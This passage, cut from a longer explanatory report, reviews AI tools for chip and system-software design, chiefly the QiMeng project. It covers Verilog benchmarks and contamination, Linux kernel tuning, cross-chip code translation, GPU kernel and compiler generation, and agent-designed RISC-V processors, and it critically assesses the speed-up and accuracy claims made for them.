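To prepare the model for careless users, the team degraded its training descriptions, for instance by deleting signal names and widths. Reinforcement learning then rewarded both correct code and useful summaries. A summary received a higher reward if it made the reference code more probable, measured by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to that code's tokens.

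Each change raised the score on RTLLM v2, from 41.0% for CodeV to 46.2% with the damaged descriptions, 52.3% with the summaries and 63.8% after reinforcement learning. Neither SALV nor CRUX matched the scores Zhu and colleagues had published for CodeV-R1, but CRUX needs at most 4,096 tokens for a problem, while reasoning models often need 16,384 or more.

### Longer designs and CVDP

The average VerilogEval answer is about 16 lines long. RealBench modules average 241 lines and come from three reusable blocks, known as IP: an encryption core, an SD card controller and a small CPU. In February 2026, Lyu and colleagues posted QiMeng-ChipV-RTL, a team of agents built for designs of this length.

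Most of its lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone (45.0% to 19.6%) came from feedback and from finding the right part of the specification. Removing the index that finds relevant passages lowered the score to 35.0%, and removing the debugger as well lowered it to 20.0%, so dividing a long job into short ones did little by itself. The original CodeV, which does fairly well on short exercises, solved 0.1% of RealBench.

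*Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (2025) introduced CVDP, a benchmark that covers a wider range of an engineer's work. Experts wrote its 783 problems in 13 categories, including changing existing code, finding bugs and writing testbenches. *ACE-RTL* (2026) describes CVDP's problems and code as several orders of magnitude longer than VerilogEval's. That looks exaggerated, since Lyu and colleagues put the average problem in one CVDP category at about 1,100 tokens, but CVDP is the harder test. In June 2025, the best models solved no more than 34% of its code-generation problems on the first attempt.

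Shi and colleagues tested CodeV-R1 on 302 of the problems, and it solved 31.7% of them. It was weakest at improving working code, where it solved 17.0%. Its overall score fell to 23.2% when it had access to a simulator and other design tools, probably because it had not been trained to use them.

RTL-Interact, the institute's successor from October 2026, learns to use those tools. It starts by imitating records of DeepSeek-V3.2 writing code, testing it and fixing the errors. Reinforcement learning then gives the highest reward to correct answers that also pass the model's own check the first time. In the 8-billion-parameter version, this stage cut the average number of tool calls from 4.7 to 1.7 per problem and raised the CVDP score from 39.5% to 44.9%. The 32-billion-parameter version reached 48.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, two general models from late 2025, each scored 51.5% with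 the same tools.

### Where general-purpose models stand

*When to Test, Repair, or Regenerate* (Pan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer general models in November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90.3% of VerilogEval v2 and 81.3% of RTLLM v2 with a single answer per problem and up to two repairs if the code did not compile. The table compares these scores with QiMeng's, but the settings differ between studies, so differences of a few points mean little.

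| Model | Date of result | Parameters | VerilogEval v2 | RTLLM v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeV-R1 | May 2025 | 7 billion | 68.8% | 68.0% |
| QiMeng-SALV | October 2025 | 7 billion | 57.1% | 62.0% |
| QiMeng-CRUX | November 2025 | 7 billion | 64.7% | 63.8% |
| RTL-Interact, with tools | October 2026 | 32 billion | 77.2% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | November 2026 | Not given | 75.2% | 74.0% |
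| GPT-5.6 Sol | November 2026 | Undisclosed | 90.3% | 81.3% |

*Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde, 2026) reports March 2026 CVDP scores of 58.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 50.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 49.7% for GPT Codex-5.3. These models answered in one pass without tools, apparently on the same 302 problems that Shi and colleagues used. Small specialised models remain attractive because a company can run them on its own machines without showing its designs to anyone, but they no longer have an advantage in accuracy.

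Much higher scores exist, but most depend on help an engineer with a new design would not have. On its own, GPT-5.4-mini solves 66.8% of VerilogEval v2. It reaches 97.5% in COEVO, a system that compares each attempt with the benchmark's own reference design. Pan and colleagues instead let GPT-5.6 Sol write its own testbench from the description, which raised its score only from 90.3% to 93.1%.

Yu and colleagues at NVIDIA made the most extensive use of feedback. Their agent, built on GPT-5.3, edits a design, runs the benchmark's official tests, reads the errors and tries again until it passes. It reached 100% on VerilogEval v2, RTLLM v2 and nine categories of CVDP. In CVDP's code-completion category, only 3.2% of problems passed after the first round, and the agent needed 82 rounds to finish. These results are strong evidence that current models can repair almost any small design when they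 have a complete test for it. Yu and colleagues do not consider hardware design solved, and say the quality of verification is one of the main remaining bottlenecks.

### Whether the models had seen the answers

VerilogEval's problems come from HDLBits, a public website of Verilog exercises, so their solutions have probably been online for years. A model trained on those solutions could score well by reproducing them. *VeriContaminated* (2025) looked for signs of this and found contamination rates near 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on both VerilogEval and RTLLM.

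The tests behind that figure are indirect. One looks at the words in a text to which a model assigns the lowest probabilities. If even those probabilities are fairly high, the text was probably in its training data. This may overstate the problem for short standard circuits, such as a ten-step counter, because there are few sensible ways to write them. Still, old benchmarks with public answers are poor evidence of skill on new designs. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026) recommends private test sets that change continually.

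For both CodeV and CodeV-R1, the CAS team removed training examples that were too similar to the benchmarks, as measured by Rouge-L. This score measures how much of two texts' wording appears in the same order, so it catches near copies but can miss a circuit written with different names and structure. The team filtered only its own training data. CodeV-R1 started from a Qwen model and learned from DeepSeek-R1, and either of those models could already have been trained on the benchmark problems.

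CVDP is better protected against memorisation because its problems are newer and NVIDIA keeps the reference solutions out of the public release. CodeV-R1's much lower score on CVDP is consistent with some memorisation of the older tests. But CVDP is also harder, which could explain the lower score too, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Use outside the academy

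Anyone can download CodeV-R1, its training code and its data. In published research, other groups use the models mostly for comparison. Pan and colleagues, at universities in China, Hong Kong and Britain, list CodeV's published score among their baselines. *GRADE-RTL* (2026) tested CodeV and eight other models on ten designs. *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* (2026) included CodeV-R1 in tests of a method that adds formal checks to generated code. No company seems to have reported using one of the models to design a commercial chip.

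### What a passing score leaves open

A module passes if it gives the expected outputs for the inputs tested. *GateTruth* (2026) examined how thorough those tests are by planting bugs in correct designs from RTLLM v2 and running the official testbenches on them. Across the 46 designs it could check, the median testbench caught 74.0% of the bugs. Some of the planted changes may not have affected the circuit's behaviour, but the result suggests a fair number of incorrect modules could pass.

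Good scores on modules are also weak evidence that a model can design a whole processor. Every module in a processor must be correct, and the modules must work together, which tests of separate modules do not check. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their work covers only individual modules, not the dependencies between them or the verification of a complete system.

Functional tests do not measure speed, power or area, so a circuit can give the right outputs in simulation and still be too slow for its clock or too large for its chip. GRADE-RTL therefore takes designs through further steps towards an FPGA or a manufactured chip. It found that some code that compiled was incomplete or failed when the tools assembled the full design.

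Lyu and colleagues measured area, delay and power for ChipV-RTL. On average, the modules they could synthesise had 2.4% less area, 4.3% less delay and 4.6% less power than the human-written originals. These figures cover only part of the benchmark, and for many modules the synthesis tool produced identical hardware from both versions. Results also varied widely between modules. One part of the encryption core used about half the power of the original, but was 38% larger and 11% slower.

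## Speed and accuracy measurements of the generated system software

A new processor needs software before anyone can use it. An operating system starts programs and shares memory and devices among them. A compiler translates a language such as C into the processor's instructions. Fast mathematical libraries matter because a few operations, such as matrix multiplication, make up over 90% of neural networks' computation, and a routine that isn't written for the chip's layout can waste most of the chip's speed.

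QiMeng has tools for all three. They use parts of the loops planned for the Software Design Agent, in which a language model writes code and other programs test, repair and time it. The published speed-ups range from a few per cent to 1,291-fold, mostly because they were measured against different baselines.

### Tuning the Linux kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system. Linux offers more than 15,000 options for building it, which would allow 2^15,000 combinations even if each were a yes or no. Testing one combination takes one to two hours, because someone has to compile, install and start the kernel, and a bad choice can stop the machine from starting.

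Chen, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *AutoOS*, gave the choice to GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early OpenAI model. The options sit in nested menus, and switching one on can make others appear or vanish. AutoOS works through the menus level by level:

1. It lists the menus and options on the current level.
2. The model discards menus that seem irrelevant to speed or likely to prevent a start.
3. For each remaining option, the model explains the likely effect on speed and then proposes a setting.
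4. AutoOS applies the settings. If new options appear, it returns to step 3.
5. After the last level, it builds and starts the kernel. If the start fails, the model looks for the option responsible, and a binary search takes over if the model cannot find it.

The choices are partly random, so each run produces a different kernel. The team made 24 runs for each system and reported the best score on UnixBench, a set of operating system tests.

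| System | Machine | Starting configuration | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyOS | RISC-V board from SiFive | Default, already tuned by hand | 309 | 335 | 8.4% |
| Fedora | Same board | Default | 207 | 260 | 25.6% |
| Ubuntu | Intel PC | Default | 3,885 | 4,238 | 9.0% |

The 25.6% gain is over Fedora's default configuration, which has to suit many users and machines. In the system paper, Zhang and colleagues present it as a gain over "manual expert optimization", but only the PolyOS configuration had been thoroughly tuned by hand, so the gain over expert work is 8.4%.

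The improvement is also limited to work that the kernel does. On PolyOS, switching between communicating processes became 24% faster and creating processes 15% faster, but arithmetic speed stayed the same. Reporting the best of 24 runs favours lucky measurements, but luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the PolyOS kernel tuned for UnixBench also did better on 37 of the 54 measures in another test suite, LMbench, and was not clearly worse on any.

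Most of the benefit comes from having the model generate explanations. Without pruning or explanations, the model changed 230 options, compared with 17 under the full method, and the PolyOS score fell to 137, less than half the default. Pruning alone brought the score to 298, still below the default, and explanations alone brought it to 332. Chen and colleagues found that the model often recommended settings it had described as harmful. Its recommendations matched its explanations in 28.6% of cases at first and in 93.4% after two rounds of explanation.

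*BYOS* (2025), a later tool for the same job, adds a structured store of knowledge about the options. Its gains of 7.1% to 155.4% are again measured against vendors' default configurations, so they do not show how it would compare with an expert either.

### Translating programs between AI chips

Each maker of AI chips has its own programming language or extensions. Nvidia's is CUDA C, AMD's is HIP, and the Chinese company Cambricon's is BANG C. Programmers have written far more for Nvidia than for anyone else, and a rival chip cannot run that code until someone rewrites it. *QiMeng-Xpiler* (Dong, Wen and colleagues, 2025), which has co-authors from Cambricon, describes a way to automate the rewriting with GPT-4 and a solver.

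GPT-4 alone makes characteristic mistakes. In one translation from CUDA C to BANG C, it told an instruction to process 1,024 numbers when the program needed 2,309. A simple program that adds two lists of 2,309 numbers can show how Xpiler deals with such an error:

1. On the Nvidia chip, many threads run the same code in parallel, and each adds one pair of numbers. GPT-4 rewrites this as an ordinary loop with a counter i that runs from 0 to 2,308.
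2. Cambricon's chip can add whole lists with one instruction. GPT-4 labels the loop as an addition, and a search engine finds the matching instruction in Cambricon's manual.
3. The instruction only works on data in a particular on-chip memory, so GPT-4 adds code to copy the lists there.
4. GPT-4 replaces the loop with the instruction but writes 1,024 as the length.
5. A unit test compares the results with those of the original program. The first 1,024 sums are right and the rest are wrong. Xpiler inserts print statements and repeatedly halves the suspect section until it has isolated the faulty line.
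6. Xpiler keeps the structure of the line and replaces the length with an unknown, L. It asks the solver Z3 for a value that makes 0 ≤ i < L cover exactly the same positions as 0 ≤ i < 2,309. The only answer is L = 2,309.

Xpiler rewrites a program using 11 kinds of step and tests it after each step. To find a fast version, it times programs on the real chip. It tries every candidate block size and uses a tree search to choose the steps and their order.

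The team tested 21 common operations in 8 sizes each, or 168 programs. The table gives the percentage that passed the unit tests after translation.

| From | To CUDA C | To HIP | To BANG C | To C for Intel's AI instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA C | – | 100 | 91.7 | 95.2 |
| HIP | 100 | – | 86.9 | 96.4 |
| BANG C | 95.8 | 97.0 | – | 95.2 |
| C for Intel's AI instructions | 98.2 | 99.4 | 88.7 | – |

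The perfect scores are for the easiest task, translating CUDA C to HIP. The two languages are very similar, and GPT-4 alone translated 96.4% of the programs after seeing a few examples. From CUDA C to BANG C, GPT-4 translated only 7.7% and OpenAI's o1 translated 48.2%, while Xpiler translated 54.2% without the solver and 91.7% with it. Having the model debug its own code instead of using the solver gave only 54.8%.

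Dong and colleagues claim too much when they say the translation has a "correctness guarantee". The solver can guarantee only that a small fragment meets the conditions Xpiler provides, and the whole program counts as correct if it passes unit tests. In translation from HIP to BANG C, 22 of the 168 programs failed even those tests.

The speed claim is also selective. The abstract reports that translated programs ran up to 2.0 times as fast as the manufacturers' libraries, but the average was 0.78 times the libraries' speed, excluding translations that failed. A program that runs about a fifth slower may still be very useful on a chip that has no existing version of it.

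The team also claims to raise programmers' productivity by up to 96 times. The figure comes from a trial in which two students and two software engineers wrote a difficult routine of about 200 lines for the Cambricon chip. The students needed about 30 days by hand. Xpiler's automatic translation took 4.5 hours of computing but did not work, and a student spent another 3 hours repairing it. The factor of 96 is based on 24-hour days. With eight-hour working days, it would be 32. On that basis, the students' own working time, excluding computing, fell from about 240 hours to 3, a factor of 80. The repaired program ran at 65% of the speed of the engineers' handwritten version, while the students' handwritten version reached 50%.

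QiMeng-MuPa handles a related task, turning C code that runs one step at a time into parallel code for a graphics processor (GPU). It trains one model to translate and another to write tests, and improves both by having each check the other's output. *CuBridge* (2026), which describes a rival approach, lists the large resources needed for training as a drawback of such methods. On the project's website, Zhang and colleagues also list BabelTower, an older tool for this task, with speed-ups of up to 347 times. The comparison is presumably with the original sequential program, which a GPU should beat easily on suitable tasks, so the figure is weak evidence of the parallel code's quality.

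### Matrix multiplication

Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications and about as many additions. A simple program fetches two numbers from memory for each multiplication, or 2n³ in total, and the processor spends most of its time waiting for them. A better program loads square blocks of b × b numbers into fast memory and uses each number b times before replacing it, which reduces the fetches to about 2n³/b. For n = 1,024 and b = 32, they fall from 2.1 billion to 67 million. The best block size depends on the chip's caches and registers, which is one reason engineers spend months tuning these routines.

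QiMeng-GEMM (short for general matrix multiplication) gives a language model general descriptions of techniques like this one and searches for a good combination by timing the results. *QiMeng-TensorOp* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to assembly code, which controls individual instructions. The user names the operation and the chip in one sentence. The model extracts the cache sizes, registers and special instructions from the chip's manual, then writes the outer loops in C. For the innermost part on CPUs, it writes a Python script that prints the assembly code, because models handle Python more reliably.

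A tree search then adjusts the block sizes and the order of instructions. To decide which branch to explore, it uses a rule called UCB, which in its usual form picks the branch with the highest value of:

v + c·√(ln M / m)

Here v is the average performance the branch has achieved, m is the number of times the search has tried it, and M is the number of times the search has visited the point where the branches divide. The constant c sets how strongly the rule favours branches with few trials. The language model receives the timings so far and suggests the next changes. For example, if increasing the block size in steps of 32 has helped, it tends to propose further steps of that size.

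The table gives the speed of the generated code divided by that of the rival library. Each range covers several matrix sizes, and the TensorOp ranges use the faster of the versions written with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

| Chip | Rival library | QiMeng-GEMM | TensorOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| C910 (RISC-V) | OpenBLAS | 1.97–2.11 | 1.90–2.51 |
| K1 (RISC-V) | OpenBLAS | – | 1.98–2.51 |
| C908 (RISC-V) | OpenBLAS | – | 0.99–1.13 |
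| Cortex-A72 (Arm) | Arm Compute Library | – | 0.94–1.02 |
| Cortex-A76 (Arm) | Arm Compute Library | – | 1.01–1.21 |
| Nvidia RTX 4070 | cuBLAS | 1.04–1.11 | – |
| Nvidia RTX 4060 | cuBLAS | – | 1.08–1.24 |
| Nvidia A100 | cuBLAS | 0.77–0.96 | 0.98–1.10 |

The generated code is about twice as fast as the rival on only two chips, and there the rival was weak. OpenBLAS reached 8 to 9 billion operations per second on the C908 but only about 5 billion on the C910, which is the more powerful design. In the TensorOp paper, Zhang and colleagues explain that the OpenBLAS routine in their K1 experiments was general C code, whereas their tool produced assembly code for the chip. (They also print identical OpenBLAS speeds for the C910 and K1 on all four non-square matrix sizes. This is probably a copying error, and it affects the C910's top figure of 2.51.)

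Automation therefore helps most where engineers have not yet tuned a library, as is usually the case with a new chip. Nvidia had already put a great deal of expert work into cuBLAS, its library for the A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, and TensorOp only roughly matches it there.

QiMeng-GEMM's results on the A100 are less relevant to neural networks than they appear, because software for large neural networks normally uses the chip's tensor cores, which are dedicated to matrix multiplication. The team used the general-purpose arithmetic units instead and reached about 18 trillion operations per second, while TensorOp reached 293 trillion with the tensor cores.

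The 1,291-fold speed-up was measured on the Cortex-A72, where TensorOp's code reached 12.91 billion operations per second, compared with 0.01 billion for a plain C program by DeepSeek-V3. Because the 0.01 billion figure is heavily rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 860 to 2,600. Arm's library reached 12.63 billion on the same task, so TensorOp's code would be 2% faster for anyone already using that library.

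The labour saved may matter more than the speed of the generated software. On the A100, TensorOp took 12 minutes to do a job that took an engineer with five years' experience 40 working hours. The claim that TensorOp cuts development costs 200-fold comes from this comparison. The comparison leaves out the work of building TensorOp, but the tool can be reused on other chips.

### Attention and the choice of rival

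Attention is the operation by which a language model relates each token of a text to the others. Its formula is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V

Q, K and V are matrices with one row per token, and d, the head dimension, is the length of each row. QKᵀ has an entry for every pair of tokens, or about 268 million for a text of 16,384 tokens. FlashAttention, a widely used method, processes these entries in blocks and never writes the full matrix to slow memory. Experts have to write a new version by hand for each generation of GPU.

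Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) found in *QiMeng-Attention* that the language models they tried could not write such code directly, so the team designed an intermediate language. Its two main kinds of statement are Copy, which moves data between memories, and Compute, which does arithmetic. If no Copy separates two Compute statements, the intermediate result stays in the fastest memory. About a dozen lines of this language replace hundreds of lines of GPU code. The model first sketches the order of the steps, then adds the block sizes, and finally translates the result into code for the chip. All the models made mistakes when they had to skip the sketch.

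The headline speed-up of 35.16 times comes from a test on the A100 with 2,048 tokens. The table compares the generated code with each alternative on that test.

| Rival | Rival's speed (trillion operations per second) | Generated code (154.7) is faster by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, unaided, using PyTorch | 4.4 | 35.16 |
| FlexAttention | 124.1 | 1.25 |
| cuDNN, Nvidia's library | 142.4 | 1.09 |
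| FlashAttention-2 | 147.7 | 1.05 |

The paper reports an even larger speedup on a similar task, where the generated code ran 895 times faster than low-level GPU code that DeepSeek-V3 had to write step by step. DeepSeek-V3's code reached only 0.12 trillion operations per second.

On the A100, the generated code was 2% to 11% faster than FlashAttention-2 in every test with a head dimension of 64. At 128, the result depended on whether the test used a causal mask, which keeps later tokens from affecting earlier ones and is standard in models that generate text. Without the mask, the generated code was 2% to 15% slower in all 18 tests. With it, the generated code was faster on short texts and roughly equal on long ones.

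Even that near tie is uncertain. The main results list DeepSeek-V3 at 194.7 trillion operations per second on the longest text, just below FlashAttention-2's 195.1. In a separate comparison of models, Zhou and colleagues report 194.7 for DeepSeek-R1 and only 185.5 for DeepSeek-V3.

The tool's advantage was larger where the expert-written versions were missing or less developed. FlashAttention-2 does not run on the older RTX 8000, where the generated code beat all the other libraries at a head dimension of 128. On a newer form of attention introduced by DeepSeek, the generated code was up to 2.15 times as fast as cuDNN. The team did not compare it with FlashMLA, DeepSeek's own library for that operation, which targets newer chips than the A100. The team also did not test the H100, although that GPU had been on sale for more than two years.

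QiMeng-Kernel, presented at the AAAI 2026 conference, applies a similar separation to a wider range of GPU routines, called kernels (unrelated to the Linux kernel). One stage chooses the optimisations and another writes them into the code in small steps. On the project's website, Zhang and colleagues report that it raised the share of correct routines by more than 50% and achieved speed-ups of up to 7.3 times. They do not say what the speed-ups were measured against.

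Many groups were working on this problem by 2026. The survey *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026) cites four of QiMeng's tools among many others. *CuTeGen* (April 2026) describes an agent that repeatedly compiles a routine, checks its output, times it and revises it. The agent receives detailed performance measurements only later in the process, because seeing them earlier can steer it towards a poor design. Its developers compared their results with those of CudaForge, another agent system, which they considered the previous state of the art.

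AI-written routines were not yet replacing expert work. *CuTeGen* says coding agents have still had a limited effect on high-performance GPU code. One likely reason, which *CuBridge* gave in May, is that such code makes up less than 0.1% of The Stack, a large public collection used to train models. QiMeng's published comparisons used GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and other models that are now well out of date. A current model would probably write much better code unaided, which would shrink the largest speed-ups without changing the results against cuBLAS or FlashAttention-2.

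### Compilers and the meaning of an error rate

Work on QiMeng has taken two approaches to automating compilers, using a language model either to help write a conventional compiler or to act as the compiler itself.

VEGA takes the first approach. Most compilers have a large part shared across processors and a separate back end for each type of processor, which turns the program into that processor's instructions. The team trained a model on existing back ends for LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, and used it to write the code for a new one. In the system paper, Zhang and colleagues report an accuracy of over 70%. VEGA also gives its code a confidence score to show engineers where to look for errors.

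The neural compiler translates C directly into assembly code. GPT-4 got fewer than half of the programs right when translating C for RISC-V. The team fine-tuned a model on examples prepared with compiler expertise and used the grammar of C to guide its output. This raised accuracy to over 99% on ExeBench, a large collection of C functions with tests. The model also compiled programs from two other collections, including the CoreMark benchmark.

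*LEGO-Compiler* (2025) reports a similar result without special training. The method splits a program into parts, translates them separately and joins the results. It correctly translated an average of 99.56% of the ExeBench test set using models from four companies, and 98.65% of a harder subset.

A mistake in VEGA's output stays in the compiler's source code, where an engineer can find it and fix it once, and the compiler behaves predictably after that. A neural compiler can make a new mistake each time it translates a program, so someone has to check every result.

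Even 99% accuracy per function is far too low for large programs. If errors are independent, a program with 100 functions has a 37% chance of being entirely correct (0.99¹⁰⁰), and one with 1,000 functions has a chance of about 1 in 23,000. The Linux kernel has over 20 million lines of code. In practice, errors may cluster in difficult functions, which would improve the odds for simple programs, but not enough for an operating system.

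The tests can also miss errors. In the LEGO-Compiler experiments, a function counted as correct if it passed ten tests. If the tests were random inputs, ten passes would show with 95% confidence only that the function fails on less than 26% of inputs. Carefully chosen tests can give stronger evidence. Still, an ordinary compiler derives its output from fixed rules, which its developers can test or even prove correct separately from any one program.

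The benchmark in *QiMeng-NeuComBack* (2025) tests how well language models translate a compiler's intermediate code into assembly code. The paper also presents a method in which a model reviews records of its own debugging and rewrites its own instructions. This raised the share of correct programs from 44% to 64% for x86-64, the instruction set of most PCs, and from 36% to 58% for 64-bit Arm. These scores are much lower than those on ExeBench, probably because the tasks and models differ.

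The speed result is more encouraging. Of the correct x86-64 programs, 87.5% ran faster than the output of Clang, a standard compiler, at its high optimisation setting -O3, which is a strong baseline. But only 64% of the programs were correct, so about 56% of all attempts were both correct and faster. A practical system could use the language model's version only when it passes thorough tests and otherwise keep Clang's, which would limit the harm from errors that the tests detect.

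### Use with the QiMeng processors

The team measured these tools on commercial hardware designed by people, including processors from SiFive, Intel and Arm, several Chinese RISC-V chips, and accelerators from Nvidia, AMD and Cambricon. None of the tools seems to have been tested on QiMeng-CPU-v1 or QiMeng-CPU-v2.

The processors' design partly explains this. Both already run Linux and implement standard RISC-V, which existing compilers can produce code for, so they have little use for a new compiler back end. TensorOp would have trouble helping them because its RISC-V routines rely on vector instructions, which work on many numbers at once, and the QiMeng processors lack even a circuit for multiplying two numbers.

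AutoOS would be the easiest to try because it needs only a machine that runs Linux and can report a score. VEGA would become useful if the programme designed a processor with new instructions that no compiler supports. TensorOp could then write fast routines for that processor if it had suitable arithmetic circuits and a manual describing them. The programme has not yet published such a combined design.

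## How QiMeng compares with other AI systems that design chips

QiMeng's developers claim a first in automated chip design, and at least three other groups have made similar claims since 2023. Most of these claims can be true at once because they cover different parts of the work. The systems can be compared by what each one received, which design stages it completed, what people decided along the way, and what its developers built or measured. QiMeng-CPU-v1 has the strongest hardware evidence of the processors compared here because it is a working chip that runs Linux. But several newer systems, which use general-purpose language models, cover much more of the design process.

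### Earlier circuits designed by machine

An adder can calculate its carries in many arrangements, which vary in size and speed. In 2021, NVIDIA researchers published PrefixRL, a method that searches these arrangements by reinforcement learning. After each change, a fixed procedure repairs the arrangement so that the circuit still adds correctly. PrefixRL's best 64-bit adder took up 25% less area than a commercial tool's adder of the same speed. NVIDIA reported in 2022 that its Hopper GPUs contained almost 13,000 copies of AI-designed circuits.

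AI-designed circuits were therefore already in commercial chips before the academy published its first processor, but each was a small part with a simple, known function. According to Cheng and colleagues, methods that learn a circuit from examples, as QiMeng's does, had produced circuits of at most about 2,500 gates.

Google worked on a later stage, floorplanning, in which designers position large blocks such as memories on the chip. Its researchers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that a reinforcement learning system could match or beat human experts' floorplans in under six hours. In 2023, a group at the University of California, San Diego reimplemented the method and found that simulated annealing and a commercial tool usually did better. Google's team replied that the group had skipped the system's pre-training and used too little computing power. *Nature* investigated, did not retract the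 paper, and published an addendum in 2024. Much of the dispute was about whether each side had tested the rival method fairly, which is also a difficulty in QiMeng's comparisons with human designs.

Chip-Chat, a 2023 project led by New York University, designed an 8-bit processor by conversing with a chatbot. *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, 2025) describes how an experienced engineer asked the chatbot for the modules, debugged its answers and kept requesting improvements until the processor worked. The team sent the design to be manufactured, a step called tape-out, through Tiny Tapeout, a service that puts many small designs on one chip. They believed it was the first tape-out of hardware description language (HDL) code written entirely by AI. A later project, ChatCPU, reported a RISC-V tape-out in 2024, according to *LLM Agent-Based Design of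 RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026).

### Processors written by language-model agents

Mohammed's own system replaces the conversation with a fixed procedure. A language model first writes a blueprint, a structured file that lists every module, its connections and shared settings such as data width. Some blueprints have more than 1,300 lines. The model then writes the HDL code and a test for each module. If a check fails, it proposes a repair and waits for an engineer to approve it. The engineer can also edit the code directly, especially after several failed attempts.

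Mohammed demonstrates the method on two simple processors. One resembles LEGv8, a teaching version of an Arm instruction set, and Mohammed loaded it onto a small FPGA board. The other is a 32-bit core similar to RISC-V, which Mohammed synthesized but did not load onto the board. The agent wrote separate modules well but was poor at making them fit together. For example, it gave the same instruction different bit patterns in different modules and connected parts with different data widths. Mohammed concludes that an engineer should stay involved from the specification onwards.

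*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent that designed a processor without a human engineer. The agent received a 219-word specification for a RISC-V core called VerCore, with five pipeline stages, a 1.6 GHz clock, at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction and the highest possible CoreMark score. The agent also had the instruction set manuals, a compiler and the simulator Spike.

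The agent wrote a design proposal, reviewed it by tracing instructions through the pipeline, and then wrote and tested each module. After joining the modules, it ran programs on both VerCore and Spike and compared the results. In one of these tests, the third value written to a register was wrong. The agent traced the error to a jump instruction. VerCore had already fetched the instruction after the jump and executed it instead of discarding it. The agent fixed the logic that discards such instructions and ran the test again.

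Within 12 hours, the agent had produced several versions of the core, complete with layouts. The fastest reached 1.48 GHz, just below the target, and scored 3,261 on CoreMark, about the same as an Intel Celeron that Krishna and colleagues date to 2011. Both figures come from software. The 7-nanometre process is an academic model that no factory uses, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet*. VerCore also has no caches of its own, so the agent tested it with a model of them, and a chip with real memory would probably score lower.

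The short document contained important engineering decisions. When the document omitted the limit of 1.5 cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes designed a processor that handled branches much more slowly. It also sometimes treated Verilog as if its lines ran in sequence, and once concluded that fewer dependent lines of code would make the circuit faster. The agent corrected that mistake using timing reports from the design tools. Krishna and colleagues believe experienced architects must still guide such systems, and Tom's Hardware reports their estimate that a production-ready chip would need five to ten experts.

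ChipOmni went further towards a complete chip, although at a much lower speed. Its developers, mainly at the University of Science and Technology of China, divided the task into three levels:

1. A minimal RISC-V processor with a testbench.
2. A five-stage processor with multiplication and division.
3. The processor combined with memory, a timer and connections to other devices, followed by a complete layout.

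One agent plans and carries out the work, another checks it with outside tools, and a third diagnoses failures and writes repair requests. A fourth condenses the growing record so that the language model receives only what it needs for the current stage. The work took 16 planning sessions, and the agents resolved 12 recorded problems without human help. Early problems included a syntax error in the start-up program and a tool that timed out. Later, the input and output pins repeatedly gave wrong values, and the agents changed the start-up program, the testbench and the processor itself. The last repairs were to the layout tools' settings.

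*ChipOmni* reports thorough checks of the layout (physical sign-off). The first attempt at wiring broke the manufacturing rules in 82,385 places, and seven rounds of rerouting removed every violation. Two separate tools confirmed that none remained, and a third found that the layout matched the netlist. Signals arrived on time under all nine combinations of operating conditions tested. However, the target clock was only 25 MHz, which allows 40 nanoseconds per tick. The slowest path had almost 24 nanoseconds to spare, so by the same analysis the chip could run at about 62 MHz.

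Sign-off shows that a factory could make the circuit, but a faulty processor can also pass it. The evidence that the processor runs programs correctly comes from simulations, and the agents themselves derived the pass criteria from the specification. In a separate experiment on 83 existing designs, ChipOmni wrote assertions (statements about a circuit that must always hold) that caught only 18.3% of deliberately planted bugs, which suggests that such checks can miss many faults. The developers have not yet manufactured the chip and say they need silicon tests to confirm that it works.

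The fastest of these processors on a real board came from the University of Tokyo. Itoh and Kadomoto started with a core that executed one instruction at a time and had agents develop it in stages. The final core can handle three instructions per clock tick and is out-of-order, meaning it can start later instructions while earlier ones wait for data. The table compares its stages of development with NaxRiscv, an open-source core designed by people. The last column gives CoreMark repetitions per second, which were measured for the final version and calculated for the others by multiplying the first two columns.

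| Core | CoreMark per MHz | Clock (MHz) | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting core | 1.36 | 25 | 34 |
| Five-stage pipeline | 2.87 | 100 | 287 |
| Two instructions at once | 3.32 | 100 | 332 |
| First out-of-order version | 5.44 | 100 | 544 |
| Final version | 5.61 | 130 | 731 |
| NaxRiscv | 5.02 | 155 | 778 |

The agents' final core does 12% more work per clock cycle than NaxRiscv, but NaxRiscv has the higher total score, partly because its developers used a faster grade of FPGA. The agents' core uses about 30,300 of the FPGA's lookup tables, its basic logic elements, compared with roughly 13,300 for NaxRiscv. The comparison is approximate because the two teams also used different compiler settings and memory arrangements.

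Testing on real hardware exposed a problem that a short simulation had missed. The agents had changed how the core predicts jumps, and the new version was faster over 10 repetitions of CoreMark but needed 10% more clock cycles over 8,000 repetitions on the FPGA. A detailed simulation then showed a sudden slowdown at repetition 238. A separate predictor had started making one memory read wait for earlier writes, and the wait prevented the events that would have corrected the prediction. The agents fixed this by having the core clear the prediction. An FPGA test took 24.5 minutes, including setup, compared with nearly four hours for a full simulation.

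People had more influence on this core than on VerCore. They set the goals for each stage, suggested major features such as out-of-order execution, approved the work and decided when to stop. For three of the changes in the final design, according to the records, people sent just 11 messages, while the agents ran 115 simulations and tried 29 versions of the code.

### Accelerators and a processor with a new architecture

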